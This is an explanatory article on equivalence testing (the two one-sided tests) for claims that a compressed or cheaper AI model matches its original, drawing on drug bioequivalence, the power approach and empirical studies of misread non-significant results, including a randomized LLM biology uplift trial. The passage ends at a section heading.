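# Equivalence testing for cheaper AI systems: the two one-sided tests (TOST) and why a non-significant difference is not enough

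## What it means to say a cheaper system performs as well

Equivalence testing is a set of statistical methods for showing that two things differ by too little to matter. It developed in drug regulation, where regulators needed to know whether a generic tablet could replace the original. The same question comes up in machine learning when a developer trains a model on less data, compresses it (for example, by storing its parameters at lower numerical precision) or replaces it with a smaller one, and then wants to tell users that they lose nothing.

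Suppose a model (the full system) scores 72.0% on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, and a compressed version of it (the cheaper system) scores 71.2%. The developer wants to write "no loss in performance" on the release page. Whether that is true depends on what "no loss" means.

Let δ stand for the true difference: the cheaper system's score minus the full system's, in percentage points, if someone could test both on every task of the relevant kind. A negative δ is a loss. Let m be the margin, the size at which a difference starts to matter. "No loss" can then mean any of these:

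1. Identity: δ = 0. The true scores are the same.
2. Equivalence: −m < δ < m. The true scores differ, if at all, by too little to matter in either direction.
3. Non-inferiority: δ > −m. The cheaper system may be better by any amount, but it is not worse by as much as the margin.

Saying that a cheaper system performs as well should rarely mean that its performance is identical. Compression alters a model's parameters and so changes some of its answers, and the gains and losses are very unlikely to cancel exactly over a wide range of tasks. Showing exact equivalence would also take an infinite sample, according to *Through the looking glass*, a 2011 article on clinical trials. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that standard tests cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but they can show that any difference is too small to matter in practice.

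Equivalence and non-inferiority differ only when the cheaper system is better by more than the margin. With a margin of 2 points, a cheaper system that truly scored 4 points higher would be non-inferior but not equivalent. "No loss" most naturally means non-inferiority. A developer who writes "behaves the same" needs to test the upper bound too, since an unexplained gain of 4 points is also a sign that something changed. Non-inferiority is the weaker claim, and *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes a non-inferiority test as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants for the same power.

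People who publish such claims seldom make clear which of these they mean. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model matched its original, taken from method papers, model cards and vendor documentation. None set a tolerance in advance. Ten used only words, such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six gave a number, but it was always a result. Singh treats "negligible degradation" as an equivalence claim, which seems right, because calling a loss negligible assumes some limit below which losses don't matter.

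### The statistics behind the claim

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, or items, and the full system gets 720 right while the cheaper one gets 712. If the claim concerns only those 1,000 items, and each system always answers the same question the same way, no statistical inference is needed. The cheaper system got eight fewer right, so a claim of "no loss" is false.

Usually the developer means something broader, and treats the items as a sample from a larger set of tasks that users might bring. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy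 is larger, because a different draw of 1,000 questions would have produced different scores. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out. Treating the items as a random sample is an idealization, since people who write benchmarks rarely draw questions at random from a well-defined set. No formula corrects for a benchmark that poorly resembles its users' tasks.

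The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value because the sample is limited. For a single score p on n items it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 72% on 1,000 items comes to 1.4 points. Comparing two systems requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. Suppose that only one system is right on 100 of the 1,000 items, the full system on 54 of them and the cheaper one on 46. The difference, cheaper minus full, is then −0.8 points with a standard error of 1.0 point. Two separate sets of 1,000 questions would have given a standard error of about 2.0 points. Using the same items removes much of the noise because the systems tend to succeed and fail together. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

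A statistical test starts with a null hypothesis about the true difference and an alternative hypothesis, which the tester accepts if the data contradict the null. In the familiar test of no difference, the null hypothesis is δ = 0. The tester divides the observed difference by its standard error to get a z-score, here −0.8. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) converts z-scores into probabilities for evaluations with more than about a hundred items. If the true difference is zero, there is a 32% chance of a z-score beyond 1 in either direction, a 5% chance of one beyond 1.96, and a less than one-in-a-million chance of one beyond 5. The chance of one beyond 0.8 is 42%.

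That 42% is the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed data if the null hypothesis were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) covers this and many related confusions. The tester also fixes a significance level in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. A p-value of 0.42 is too high to reject the null hypothesis, but that does not show that δ is zero.

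An equivalence test reverses the usual hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the systems differ by at least the margin, δ ≤ −m or δ ≥ m, and its alternative is that δ lies between these bounds. The developer therefore has to show that the cheaper system is not materially different. Schuirmann (1987) set out the hypotheses this way for drugs in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, and noted that a study that does not reject this null hypothesis has failed to show equivalence but has not shown that the products differ. A further study of the same products might still show that they are equivalent.

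Any test can go wrong in two ways, and the reversal changes what each of them costs.

| Test | Null hypothesis | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | δ = 0 | Announcing a difference that does not exist | Missing a real difference |
| Equivalence | δ ≤ −m or δ ≥ m | Announcing equivalence when the systems differ by m or more | Failing to certify a cheaper system that is good enough |

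In an equivalence test, a false positive means declaring the cheaper system equivalent when it is materially worse, which harms the people who use it. The significance level caps the rate of this error. A false negative mostly harms the developer, who keeps paying for the full system or has to run a larger evaluation.

A test's power is the probability that it reaches its positive conclusion under a given assumption about the true scores. If the cheaper system were truly 2 points worse, the ordinary test on these 1,000 items would detect a difference only about 52% of the time. If the two true scores were exactly equal, an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, at the 0.05 level, would confirm equivalence only about 28% of the time. A cheaper system that is just as good can therefore easily fail the equivalence test on a benchmark of ordinary size. With 4,000 items and the same rate of disagreement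 between the systems, the chance of confirming equivalence rises to about 98%.

A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true difference at a stated rate. The 95% interval here is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −2.8 to +1.2 points. The 90% interval uses 1.645 standard errors and runs from −2.4 to +0.8. An interval is also the set of true differences that the data fail to reject. Both intervals include zero, so the data do not show a loss. Both also include −2, so with a 2-point margin the data show neither equivalence nor non-inferiority. The result is inconclusive, and the developer can report only that the cheaper system scored 0.8 points lower, with a 90% interval from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 0.8.

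*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found that people make fewer mistakes with confidence intervals than with significance tests, but many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

### Generic drugs and the 0.80 to 1.25 rule

Drug regulators faced this problem decades before machine learning researchers did. Schall and Endrenyi (2010), in *Bioequivalence*, trace public concern to reports in the early 1970s of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug. American doctors were then prescribing more generic versions of it, and a British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally raised the amount patients absorbed from one brand. It became clear that two tablets with the same dose of the same drug could deliver different amounts to the blood.

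In a bioequivalence study, between 18 and 60 healthy volunteers take both a generic drug and the original, half in each order, with time in between for the body to clear the first. *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes this design and credits Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with the method that analysts now apply to the results. Investigators use repeated blood samples to work out each volunteer's total exposure to the drug over time and its peak concentration, then compare the averages for the generic with those for the original.

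The standard practice used to be to test the hypothesis of no difference and, if the test did not reject it, to check that the test's estimated power had been at least 80%. Schuirmann objected that this tested the wrong hypothesis. In 1992 FDA recommended two one-sided tests instead, which check the data against each equivalence bound separately. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic drug's geometric mean to the original's must lie entirely within 0.80 to 1.25. A geometric mean is an average taken on a logarithmic scale.

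Since 1.25 is 1/0.80, it makes no difference which product goes on top of the ratio. On the logarithmic scale the limits are −0.223 and +0.223, symmetric around zero, a property that *Switching Design for Assessment of Interchangeability in Biosimilar Studies* also notes. The whole interval has to fit within the limits, so the rule does not, as people sometimes suppose, let a generic deliver 20% less drug on average. A product with an estimated ratio of 0.85 and an interval from 0.79 to 0.91 fails. The current guidance, FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), requires the ends of the interval, after rounding, to be at least 80.00% and at most 125.00%. The statute behind it still refers to products that "do not show a significant difference", which read literally is the old test.

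FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft that the agency finalized in May 2026, attributes the figures to a clinical judgment that a product outside the range should not reach the market. Schuirmann likewise wrote that the bounds should be set by specialists in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!"

The model comparison has the same form as the drug comparison. A cheaper substitute is compared with a costly reference, the two need not be identical, and someone has to decide how large a gap is tolerable. The burden of proof is on the substitute. The design is also similar, since both systems answer the same questions much as each volunteer takes both drugs. Noisy measurements cause trouble in both cases. Schall and Endrenyi discuss drugs whose absorption varies so much from one occasion to the next that a study may need 100 subjects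 or more, and a product can fail to prove equivalent to itself. The 28% power above reflects the same problem.

The limits used for drugs do not suit benchmark scores. A ratio of 0.80 would let a cheaper system fall from 72% to 57.6%, which users would see as a loss. The upper limit also matters less for benchmarks. Too much digoxin poisons people, so a drug regulator must guard against excess as firmly as against shortfall, but a benchmark score that is too high is rarely dangerous in itself. This is one reason model developers often need to show only non-inferiority.

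A bioequivalence study measures drug levels in the blood and assumes that equal levels have equal effects on health. Schall and Endrenyi report that this assumption has held up well, with literature searches finding essentially no therapeutic failures among products shown to be bioequivalent. But the assumption has a physical basis, because a generic contains the same molecule as the original. A smaller or compressed model computes something different from the model it replaces and can reach the same score by getting different questions right, so separate evidence is needed to show that equal scores mean equal usefulness.

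FDA also requires an applicant for a generic drug to submit every bioequivalence study of the same formulation, including failed ones, and says the applicant should explain the failures. No comparable rule applies to a model developer, who chooses the benchmark, the margin and what to publish. The developer can compare two models on five benchmarks and report only the most flattering result.

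## Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

A test for a difference between two systems can be non-significant because they perform equally well or because the evaluation was too small or too noisy to detect the gap between them, and the p-value alone cannot distinguish these cases. Yet a developer who wants to show that a cheaper system performs as well as a more expensive one usually runs both on the same benchmark, gets a p-value above 0.05, and reports that there is no difference.

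### What a large p-value leaves open

A large p-value in the ordinary test means only that the data are consistent with a true difference of zero. Other differences may fit the data just as well or better.

Suppose a developer scores a full system and a cheaper one on the same 100 items. On 88 items the systems are both right or both wrong, on 8 only the full system is right, and on 4 only the cheaper one is. The cheaper system therefore scores 4 points lower, with a standard error of 3.4 points, and a test of the null hypothesis of no difference gives a p-value of 0.25. Testing the null hypothesis that the cheaper system is truly 8 points worse gives the same p-value, because the observed loss of 4 points is as far from 8 as it is from zero. The p-value therefore can't be taken as proof of no loss, since the same reasoning would make it proof of an 8-point loss.

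The significance level does not limit how often the test misses a real loss, which depends on the size of the loss and the number of items. Suppose the cheaper system is truly 5 points worse and the discordance rate (the share of items on which exactly one system is right) is 12%, the median Singh found for compressed models on public benchmarks. Then, on average, the full system alone is right on 8.5% of items and the cheaper one alone on 3.5%. The variance of the difference on a single item is the discordance rate minus the square of the true difference, 0.12 − 0.05² = 0.1175, so the standard error on 100 items is √(0.1175/100), or 3.4 points.

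To be significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 × 3.4 = 6.7 points. The observed differences vary around a loss of 5 points, so by the normal approximation only about 31% of evaluations reach that threshold. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, would detect the loss even less often. In the other 69% of evaluations, the developer finds "no significant difference" and releases a system that fails on five more tasks in every hundred.

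If the two systems performed equally well, the test would be non-significant 95% of the time. So this result is only about 1.4 times as likely under a match as under a 5-point loss. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities were equally likely should put the chance of a match at 58% after a non-significant result.

In an example from physiology, Tomek and colleagues compare heart rates in two small groups and get a p-value of 0.28, which a careless writer would report as "heart rate did not differ". If only differences above 3 beats a minute matter, these data are inconclusive. In a second example with many more measurements, the difference is again non-significant, but the data show that the groups are equivalent within 3 beats a minute.

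### Why a small evaluation suits the developer

The chance of missing a 5-point loss grows as the evaluation shrinks. With the same 12% discordance rate, the normal approximation gives:

| Shared items | Standard error (points) | Chance of "no significant difference" when the cheaper system is truly 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.8 | 82% |
| 100 | 3.4 | 69% |
| 200 | 2.4 | 46% |
| 400 | 1.7 | 17% |
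| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.4% |

A developer who hopes to report no difference therefore does best with a short benchmark, which is also the cheapest to run. In Singh's words, "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". Sloppy grading has the same effect, because noise raises the standard error and makes a real loss harder to detect. An honest team can also miss a real loss if it is short of time, runs only 100 items and moves on after seeing no significant loss.

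Economists face the same incentive. Fitzgerald (2024) explains in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* that the ordinary test starts by assuming there is no difference, which is what these researchers want to show, so the burden of proof no longer falls on them and imprecision becomes "good". This tempts them into what Fitzgerald calls "reverse p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until a result stops being significant, rather than until it becomes significant as in ordinary p-hacking.

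Treating a non-significant difference as equality also penalizes developers who run large evaluations. Suppose the cheaper system is half a point worse, and everyone agrees that this is too small to matter. On 50,000 items at the same discordance rate, the test would find a significant difference about 90% of the time. The developer would then have to report that the cheaper system is worse, while a rival with a worse system and only 100 items could report no significant difference. A non-significant difference is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for equivalence.

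### Adding a power requirement

A non-significant result is still sometimes good evidence against a loss in performance. With 1,000 items, a system that was truly 5 points worse would produce a non-significant result only about once in 250 evaluations, so such a result is strong evidence against a loss of that size. The obvious fix is to accept "no difference" only from an evaluation that had a good chance of detecting a difference.

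Drug analysts used to follow the power approach, which accepted a non-significant difference as evidence of equivalence only if the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a true difference as large as the equivalence bound. The rationale was that such a test would probably have detected a difference that large. With bounds of plus and minus 5 points, the 100-item evaluation could not support a claim of equivalence under this rule, because its power was 31%.

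The power approach is the best version of the old practice, but it still fails. Schuirmann showed this in 1987 with an example in which the bounds are −20 and +20 and the study has 10 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data there is for estimating the noise. A drug study of this type with 12 subjects has 10. At that size, the estimated power reaches 80% when the standard error is 6.44 or less. Suppose the observed difference is 10 and the standard error is 6. The difference is 1.67 standard errors from zero, short of the 2.23 needed for significance, so the products count as equivalent under the power approach. If a more precise study finds the same difference of 10 with a standard error of only 2, the difference is 5 standard errors from zero. The test is now significant, so the products don't count as equivalent.

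These verdicts are backwards. The 90% confidence interval from the better study runs from 6.4 to 13.6, well inside the bounds. The interval from the noisier study runs from −0.9 to 20.9, so a difference too large to tolerate remains possible. The two one-sided tests would find equivalence in the better study but not in the noisier one.

Requiring more power cannot fix the problem, because the null hypothesis is still that the difference is zero. To be non-significant, an estimate must lie within a fixed number of standard errors of zero, so the permitted range shrinks as the study becomes more precise. In Schuirmann's example, the power approach allows an observed difference of up to 14 when the standard error is 6.44, 4.5 when it is 2, and 1.1 when it is 0.5. A study with no noise could establish equivalence only if the observed difference were exactly zero.

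The same thing would happen with benchmarks. Suppose the equivalence bounds are plus and minus 5 points and the discordance rate is 12%. On 400 items, the full system alone is right on 30 and the cheaper one alone on 18, a loss of 3.0 points. The p-value is 0.08 and the estimated power is above 80%, so the cheaper system passes under the power approach, even though the 90% interval extends to a loss of 5.8 points, outside the bounds. On 4,000 items, the counts are 270 and 210, a loss of 1.5 points, half as large. This difference is significant, so the cheaper system fails under the power approach, even though the 90% interval extends only to a loss of 2.4 points, within the bounds.

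Schuirmann also calculated how often the power approach declares equivalence when the true difference sits exactly on a bound, the worst case for a false positive. This rate varies with the precision of the study, which nobody knows exactly in advance. Many users assumed it was 5%, because they ran the test at the 0.05 level, and others assumed 20%, the complement of 80% power. The rate peaks at 0.060 with 10 degrees of freedom, 0.096 with 40 and 0.119 with 100, and the peak approaches 0.20 as the degrees of freedom increase further. An evaluation with thousands of items could therefore have a false positive rate more than three times the nominal 5% if its precision is close to the level at which the rate peaks.

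In very precise studies, the power approach has the opposite problem of rejecting products whose true difference is within the bound. When the standard error is one eighth of the bound, it almost never accepts a product whose true difference is 60% of the bound. On a benchmark of about 3,000 items, it would nearly always reject a cheaper system with a true loss of 3 points, even though the developer had decided beforehand to tolerate any loss under 5.

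Schuirmann found that, under some conditions, using the power approach correctly finds products equivalent more often than using two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level, but only where the power approach's false positive rate exceeds 5%. Someone willing to accept that higher rate can run the two one-sided tests at that significance level and do at least as well.

### How often researchers make the mistake

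Statisticians have warned for decades against reading non-significance as equality, but researchers keep doing it. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding, published in ten psychology journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They took a statement about such a finding from each discussion section and judged whether it treated the effect as absent. They estimated that 81% of articles did so (95% confidence interval 76% to 85%). Only about 5% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it.

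The 81% is probably an overestimate. When an article contained several suitable statements, the researchers chose the one that best revealed how its authors understood non-significance, which was very often incorrect. They also counted as errors phrases such as "X did not predict Y", which some writers may use as shorthand for a non-significant result. Two independent coders agreed on whether a statement was a misreading 79% of the time. A stricter count that includes only articles making a claim about people in general, such as "men and women do not differ", still gives 54% to 62%. None of the 599 articles specified the smallest effect that would have mattered. The error rates for the three years were 82%, 85% and 78%, and the differences between them were not significant, so the data do not show whether the error is becoming less common.

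Murphy and colleagues studied how claims were worded, but a badly worded claim can still be true and supported by its data. Fitzgerald checked whether the data supported 135 claims of no effect, made in the abstracts of 81 articles in the five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2023, by running equivalence tests on the estimates behind them. The bounds were generous. One set treated any effect below 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, and the other any correlation below 0.1, although more than a quarter of all published estimates in economics are smaller than that. Even so, 36% to 39% of the estimates failed the tests with the first set of bounds and 61% to 63% with the second.

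These figures mean that the evidence was too weak to support what the abstracts asserted. They do not mean that half the claims are false, because a failed equivalence test does not show that the effect exists. About a third of the estimates came from analyses with less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Fitzgerald surveyed 62 researchers, and the typical respondent considered a failure rate of 11% to 13% acceptable but expected one of 35% to 38%.

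### A safety trial with no significant difference

Misreading a non-significant result is most dangerous when "no difference" is the reassuring answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of whether large language models (LLMs) help people with little laboratory experience do the kind of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Such help could make biological weapons easier to produce. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 novices worked with ordinary internet access, and another 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

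Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A one-sided test for a benefit gave a p-value of 0.759. The completion rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval rules out LLM access having multiplied the completion rate by more than 2.6 or cut it to less than about a quarter. It does not rule out a halving, no effect or a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, a factor of 2.15, which lies inside the interval. The trial was more informative in percentage points. Because so few people finished in either group, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, which excludes the 22-point rise they had planned to detect. Whether the trial ruled out a large effect therefore depends on whether "large" means a ratio or a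 difference, and no one had set a margin on either scale.

The low completion rates also weakened the test. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling, so even the power approach would not have permitted a conclusion of "no difference". *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. With two more successes, the LLM group would have been ahead.

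The paper's wording varies. It accurately reports that the researchers "did not observe a significant difference", and it calls the trial "underpowered to detect significant effects due to unexpectedly low completion rates". But the abstract concludes that LLMs "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". That is a claim about the size of the effect, and it holds only if a doubling would not count as substantial. The same sentence adds that LLMs "were associated with a modest performance benefit", and the other results lean that way. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a post hoc analysis that pooled all five estimated that LLMs multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess from the whole trial is therefore a modest benefit, which readers would miss if they saw only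 "no significant difference".

In a post published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's organizers wrote that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, but warned against using such trials as the sole basis for assessing risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after the results came out. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

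It was reasonable to lower the forecasts somewhat. The median forecast had been 12% completion without LLMs and 27% with them, and the trial excludes that 15-point gain. The internet-only group also did worse than expected, which suggests that the work is harder for novices than people had thought. Both reasons would hold even if LLMs made some difference.

Other readers went further and explained why LLMs had failed to help, although the trial had not established that they failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that some people took the result as confirmation that hands-on know-how is the real barrier, while others argued that the models of 2025 were not good enough. From the participants' conversations with the models, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer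 make, so a new trial could well find a larger effect. The new trial would have to be bigger to detect that effect reliably. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet-only group's completion rate, a trial needs about 250 people in each group.

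## How the two one-sided tests work

To show that two systems are equivalent, a developer has to rule out both a loss and a gain as large as the margin. The two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) does this with two ordinary tests, one for each bound. Each test works like the usual test of no difference, except that it measures how far the observed difference lies from a bound instead of from zero.

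### The procedure step by step

The two systems from the opening example scored 72.0% and 71.2% on the same 1,000 items. If the discordance rate is 12%, the full system alone is right on 64 items and the cheaper one alone on 56. The developer has chosen a margin of 2 points, based on what users would notice.

1. Fix the equivalence bounds before seeing any scores. Here the lower bound L is −2 points and the upper bound U is +2 points.
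2. State a null hypothesis for each bound. One is δ ≤ −2, meaning that the cheaper system is worse by 2 points or more. The other is δ ≥ 2, meaning that it is better by 2 points or more.
3. Calculate the observed difference d and its standard error SE. Here d = −0.8 and SE = 1.095.
4. Calculate a test statistic for each bound: z_L = (d − L)/SE = (−0.8 + 2)/1.095 = 1.10, and z_U = (d − U)/SE = (−0.8 − 2)/1.095 = −2.56.
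5. Convert each statistic to a one-sided p-value. If the true loss were exactly 2 points, the chance of a z_L of 1.10 or higher would be 0.14. If the true gain were exactly 2 points, the chance of a z_U of −2.56 or lower would be 0.005.
6. Declare equivalence only if both p-values are below the significance level, usually 0.05. Report the larger of the two.

In this example, the data rule out a gain of 2 points but not a loss of 2 points, so the developer cannot declare equivalence and reports p = 0.14. The developer reports the larger p-value because both tests have to succeed, and if the larger p-value is below 0.05, the smaller one must be too. Statistical software follows the same rule, as SAS's *TOST Equivalence Test* explains. Multiplying the two p-values, which would give 0.0007 here, is a mistake because strong evidence against a gain would then make up for weak evidence against a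 loss.

The bounds can be different distances from zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, allows pairs such as −0.2 and +0.4. The developer needs to set the bounds before seeing the data, because a developer who already knows that the loss could be as large as 2.6 points can choose a margin of 3 and pass. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) raises the same concern about drug trials. It says that a company that set out to show that its drug is better can rarely switch to a non-inferiority claim once the trial has started, partly because it would probably be choosing the margin with knowledge of the results.

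With 4,000 items and the same difference and discordance rate, the standard error halves to 0.548 and z_L doubles to 2.19. The larger p-value is now 0.014, and the developer can declare the systems equivalent.

### The standard error for paired and for independent scores

The design of the evaluation enters the procedure only through the standard error and, in small samples, the reference distribution. When both systems answer the same n items, the scores are paired, and

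SE = √[(s_C² + s_F² − 2·r·s_C·s_F)/n],

where s_C and s_F are the standard deviations of the cheaper and the full system's item scores and r is the correlation between them. For right-or-wrong answers, the expression above n is again the discordance rate minus the square of the difference, with both as fractions. For 1,000 items this gives √[(0.12 − 0.008²)/1,000] = 0.01095, or 1.095 points.

When the systems answer separate sets of items, the correlation term disappears:

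SE = √(s_C²/n_C + s_F²/n_F).

For right-or-wrong scores, s² is p(1 − p), where p is the proportion correct. If each system were tested on a separate set of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference would be √[(0.712 × 0.288 + 0.720 × 0.280)/1,000] = 0.0202, or 2.02 points. Pairing reduces the standard error here because the two systems' scores have a correlation of about 0.7.

With a standard error of 2.02 points, the developer could not show equivalence within 2 points even if the two scores were identical. Each test requires the observed difference to lie at least 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points, inside its bound. In general, nobody can show equivalence when the standard error exceeds the margin divided by 1.645, which is 1.22 points here. Schuirmann considered this sensible because such an estimate is too imprecise to establish whether the systems are equivalent. For paired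 scores with a 12% discordance rate, an evaluation therefore needs at least about 812 items to show equivalence within 2 points.

Above that minimum, the test allows a larger observed difference as precision improves. To pass, the two scores must be within 0.2 points at 1,000 items, 1.1 points at 4,000 and 1.55 points at 16,000. The limit approaches the full 2 points as the number of items grows, whereas under the power approach it shrinks.

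With small samples, the tester replaces the 1.645 threshold with a higher one from Student's t distribution, because the standard error is itself an estimate. In Schuirmann's example with 10 degrees of freedom, the threshold is 1.81. For independent groups, Tomek and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test by default, because it does not assume that the groups have equal variances. Lakens recommends it whenever the groups differ in size.

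Lakens works through a case with independent groups. An earlier study found that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. In a replication, 95 people in a control group averaged 5.25 on a 7-point scale, and 89 people exposed to organic food averaged 5.22. The pooled standard deviation was 0.894, giving a standard error of 0.132. With bounds of −0.384 and +0.384, the two test statistics are (0.03 + 0.384)/0.132 = 3.14 and (0.03 − 0.384)/0.132 = −2.69, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. The larger p-value is below 0.05, so the replication ruled out any effect larger than 0.384 scale points in either direction, which a non-significant difference alone could not do.

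### Why the interval is 90% and not 95%

Instead of calculating p-values, a developer can look at whether a confidence interval lies inside the bounds. The two methods always agree, and a little algebra shows why. The test against the lower bound succeeds at the 0.05 level when

(d − L)/SE > 1.645, which is the same as d − 1.645·SE > L.

The test against the lower bound succeeds when d − 1.645·SE, the lower end of the 90% interval, is greater than L. Similarly, the test against the upper bound succeeds when d + 1.645·SE, the upper end of the interval, is less than U. Both tests therefore succeed exactly when the whole 90% interval lies between L and U.

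For the 1,000-item evaluation, the 90% interval runs from −2.60 to +1.00 points. It extends below the lower bound of −2, so the developer cannot declare equivalence. For the 4,000-item evaluation, the interval runs from −1.70 to +0.10 points, which is inside the bounds, so the developer can declare equivalence.

A 5% test is paired with a 90% interval because only half of the interval's misses can lead to a false declaration of equivalence. The interval misses the true difference in 10% of evaluations, lying entirely above it in 5% and entirely below it in 5%. If the cheaper system is truly 2 points worse, an interval that lies too low makes it look even worse than it is, so only one that lies too high can make it seem equivalent.

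Requiring the 95% interval to lie inside the bounds is the same as running each test at the 0.025 level. This is a legitimate choice, but it is stricter than using the 90% interval and can give a different result. Suppose the cheaper system scores 1.0 point lower on 4,000 items. The 90% interval runs from −1.90 to −0.10, inside the bounds, and the TOST p-value is 0.034, so the systems are equivalent at the 5% level. The 95% interval runs from −2.07 to +0.07, which crosses the lower bound, so they are not equivalent at the 2.5% level.

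To test whether the systems differ at all, use the 95% interval, which corresponds to the ordinary two-sided test at the 0.05 level. In the same example, that test is not significant (p = 0.07) and the 95% interval includes zero, but the 90% interval excludes it. A report that tests for both equivalence and a difference therefore needs both intervals, and SAS's software displays both for this reason.

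### Why two tests need no correction

Researchers who run several tests usually have to make each one stricter, since every extra test is another opportunity for a false positive. TOST involves two tests at the 5% level, yet the chance of falsely declaring equivalence is still at most 5%. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the systems are not equivalent. Then either δ ≤ −2 or δ ≥ 2, so one of the two null hypotheses is true. Say it is δ ≤ −2.
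2. The developer declares equivalence only after rejecting both null hypotheses. A false declaration therefore requires rejecting δ ≤ −2, which is true.
3. A test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.
4. The developer must also reject δ ≥ 2. An additional requirement can make false declarations rarer but never more common.

The same argument applies if δ ≥ 2 is true. It does not require the two tests to be independent, and they are dependent because both use the same d and SE.

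Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Berger and Hsu applied the idea to bioequivalence in 1996. The overall null hypothesis is the union of two possibilities (too bad or too good), and the tester rejects it only if both tests succeed, which is the intersection. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, contrast it with the union-intersection test. In a union-intersection test, running each individual test at the 5% level produces an overall error rate above 5%, so each one has to be stricter.

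Suppose a cheaper system is truly 2 points worse on each of five benchmarks, and a developer announces equivalence if the system passes on any one of them. If the results are independent and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of a false announcement is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A developer who instead claims equivalence on all five benchmarks only if all five tests pass needs no correction, because the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. However, a system that really is equivalent is also less likely to pass under this rule.

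*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, the international guideline known as ICH E9, says that TOST controls the error rate because the two null hypotheses cannot both be true. The proof above does not need that fact, but it does mean that at most one of the statements "it is not worse by 2 points" and "it is not better by 2 points" can be false. A developer can therefore report either statement on its own if its test succeeds, and still have at most a 5% chance of saying something false. In the 1,000-item evaluation, the developer may report that the cheaper system is not better by 2 points, though that finding may be of little use.

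In small evaluations, TOST's true error rate is well below 5%. If the cheaper system is exactly 2 points worse and the evaluation has 1,000 items, TOST leads to a false declaration of equivalence only about 2.8% of the time, because an estimate far enough above the lower bound to pass is often too close to the upper bound. The same strictness means that a cheaper system whose true score exactly matched the full system's would pass only about 14% of the time. Statisticians have devised other tests that find equivalence more often in noisy studies, although the early ones kept to the 5% limit only approximately. These tests offer little advantage once an evaluation is reasonably precise. At 4,000 items, TOST's error rate in this example is already 5.0%.

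The 5% limit covers only the error from sampling items, not flaws in measurement, and flaws in equivalence studies tend to favor the conclusion the investigator wants. ICH E9 warns about this for drug trials, in which patients who skip their medicine make two treatments look alike. Random grading errors have a similar effect on benchmarks. If a grader wrongly marks 20% of each system's answers, at random, a true loss of 3 points shrinks to an expected 1.8 points in the recorded scores. That is inside the 2-point margin, so with enough items the developer would almost certainly wrongly declare equivalence.

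### The four possible results

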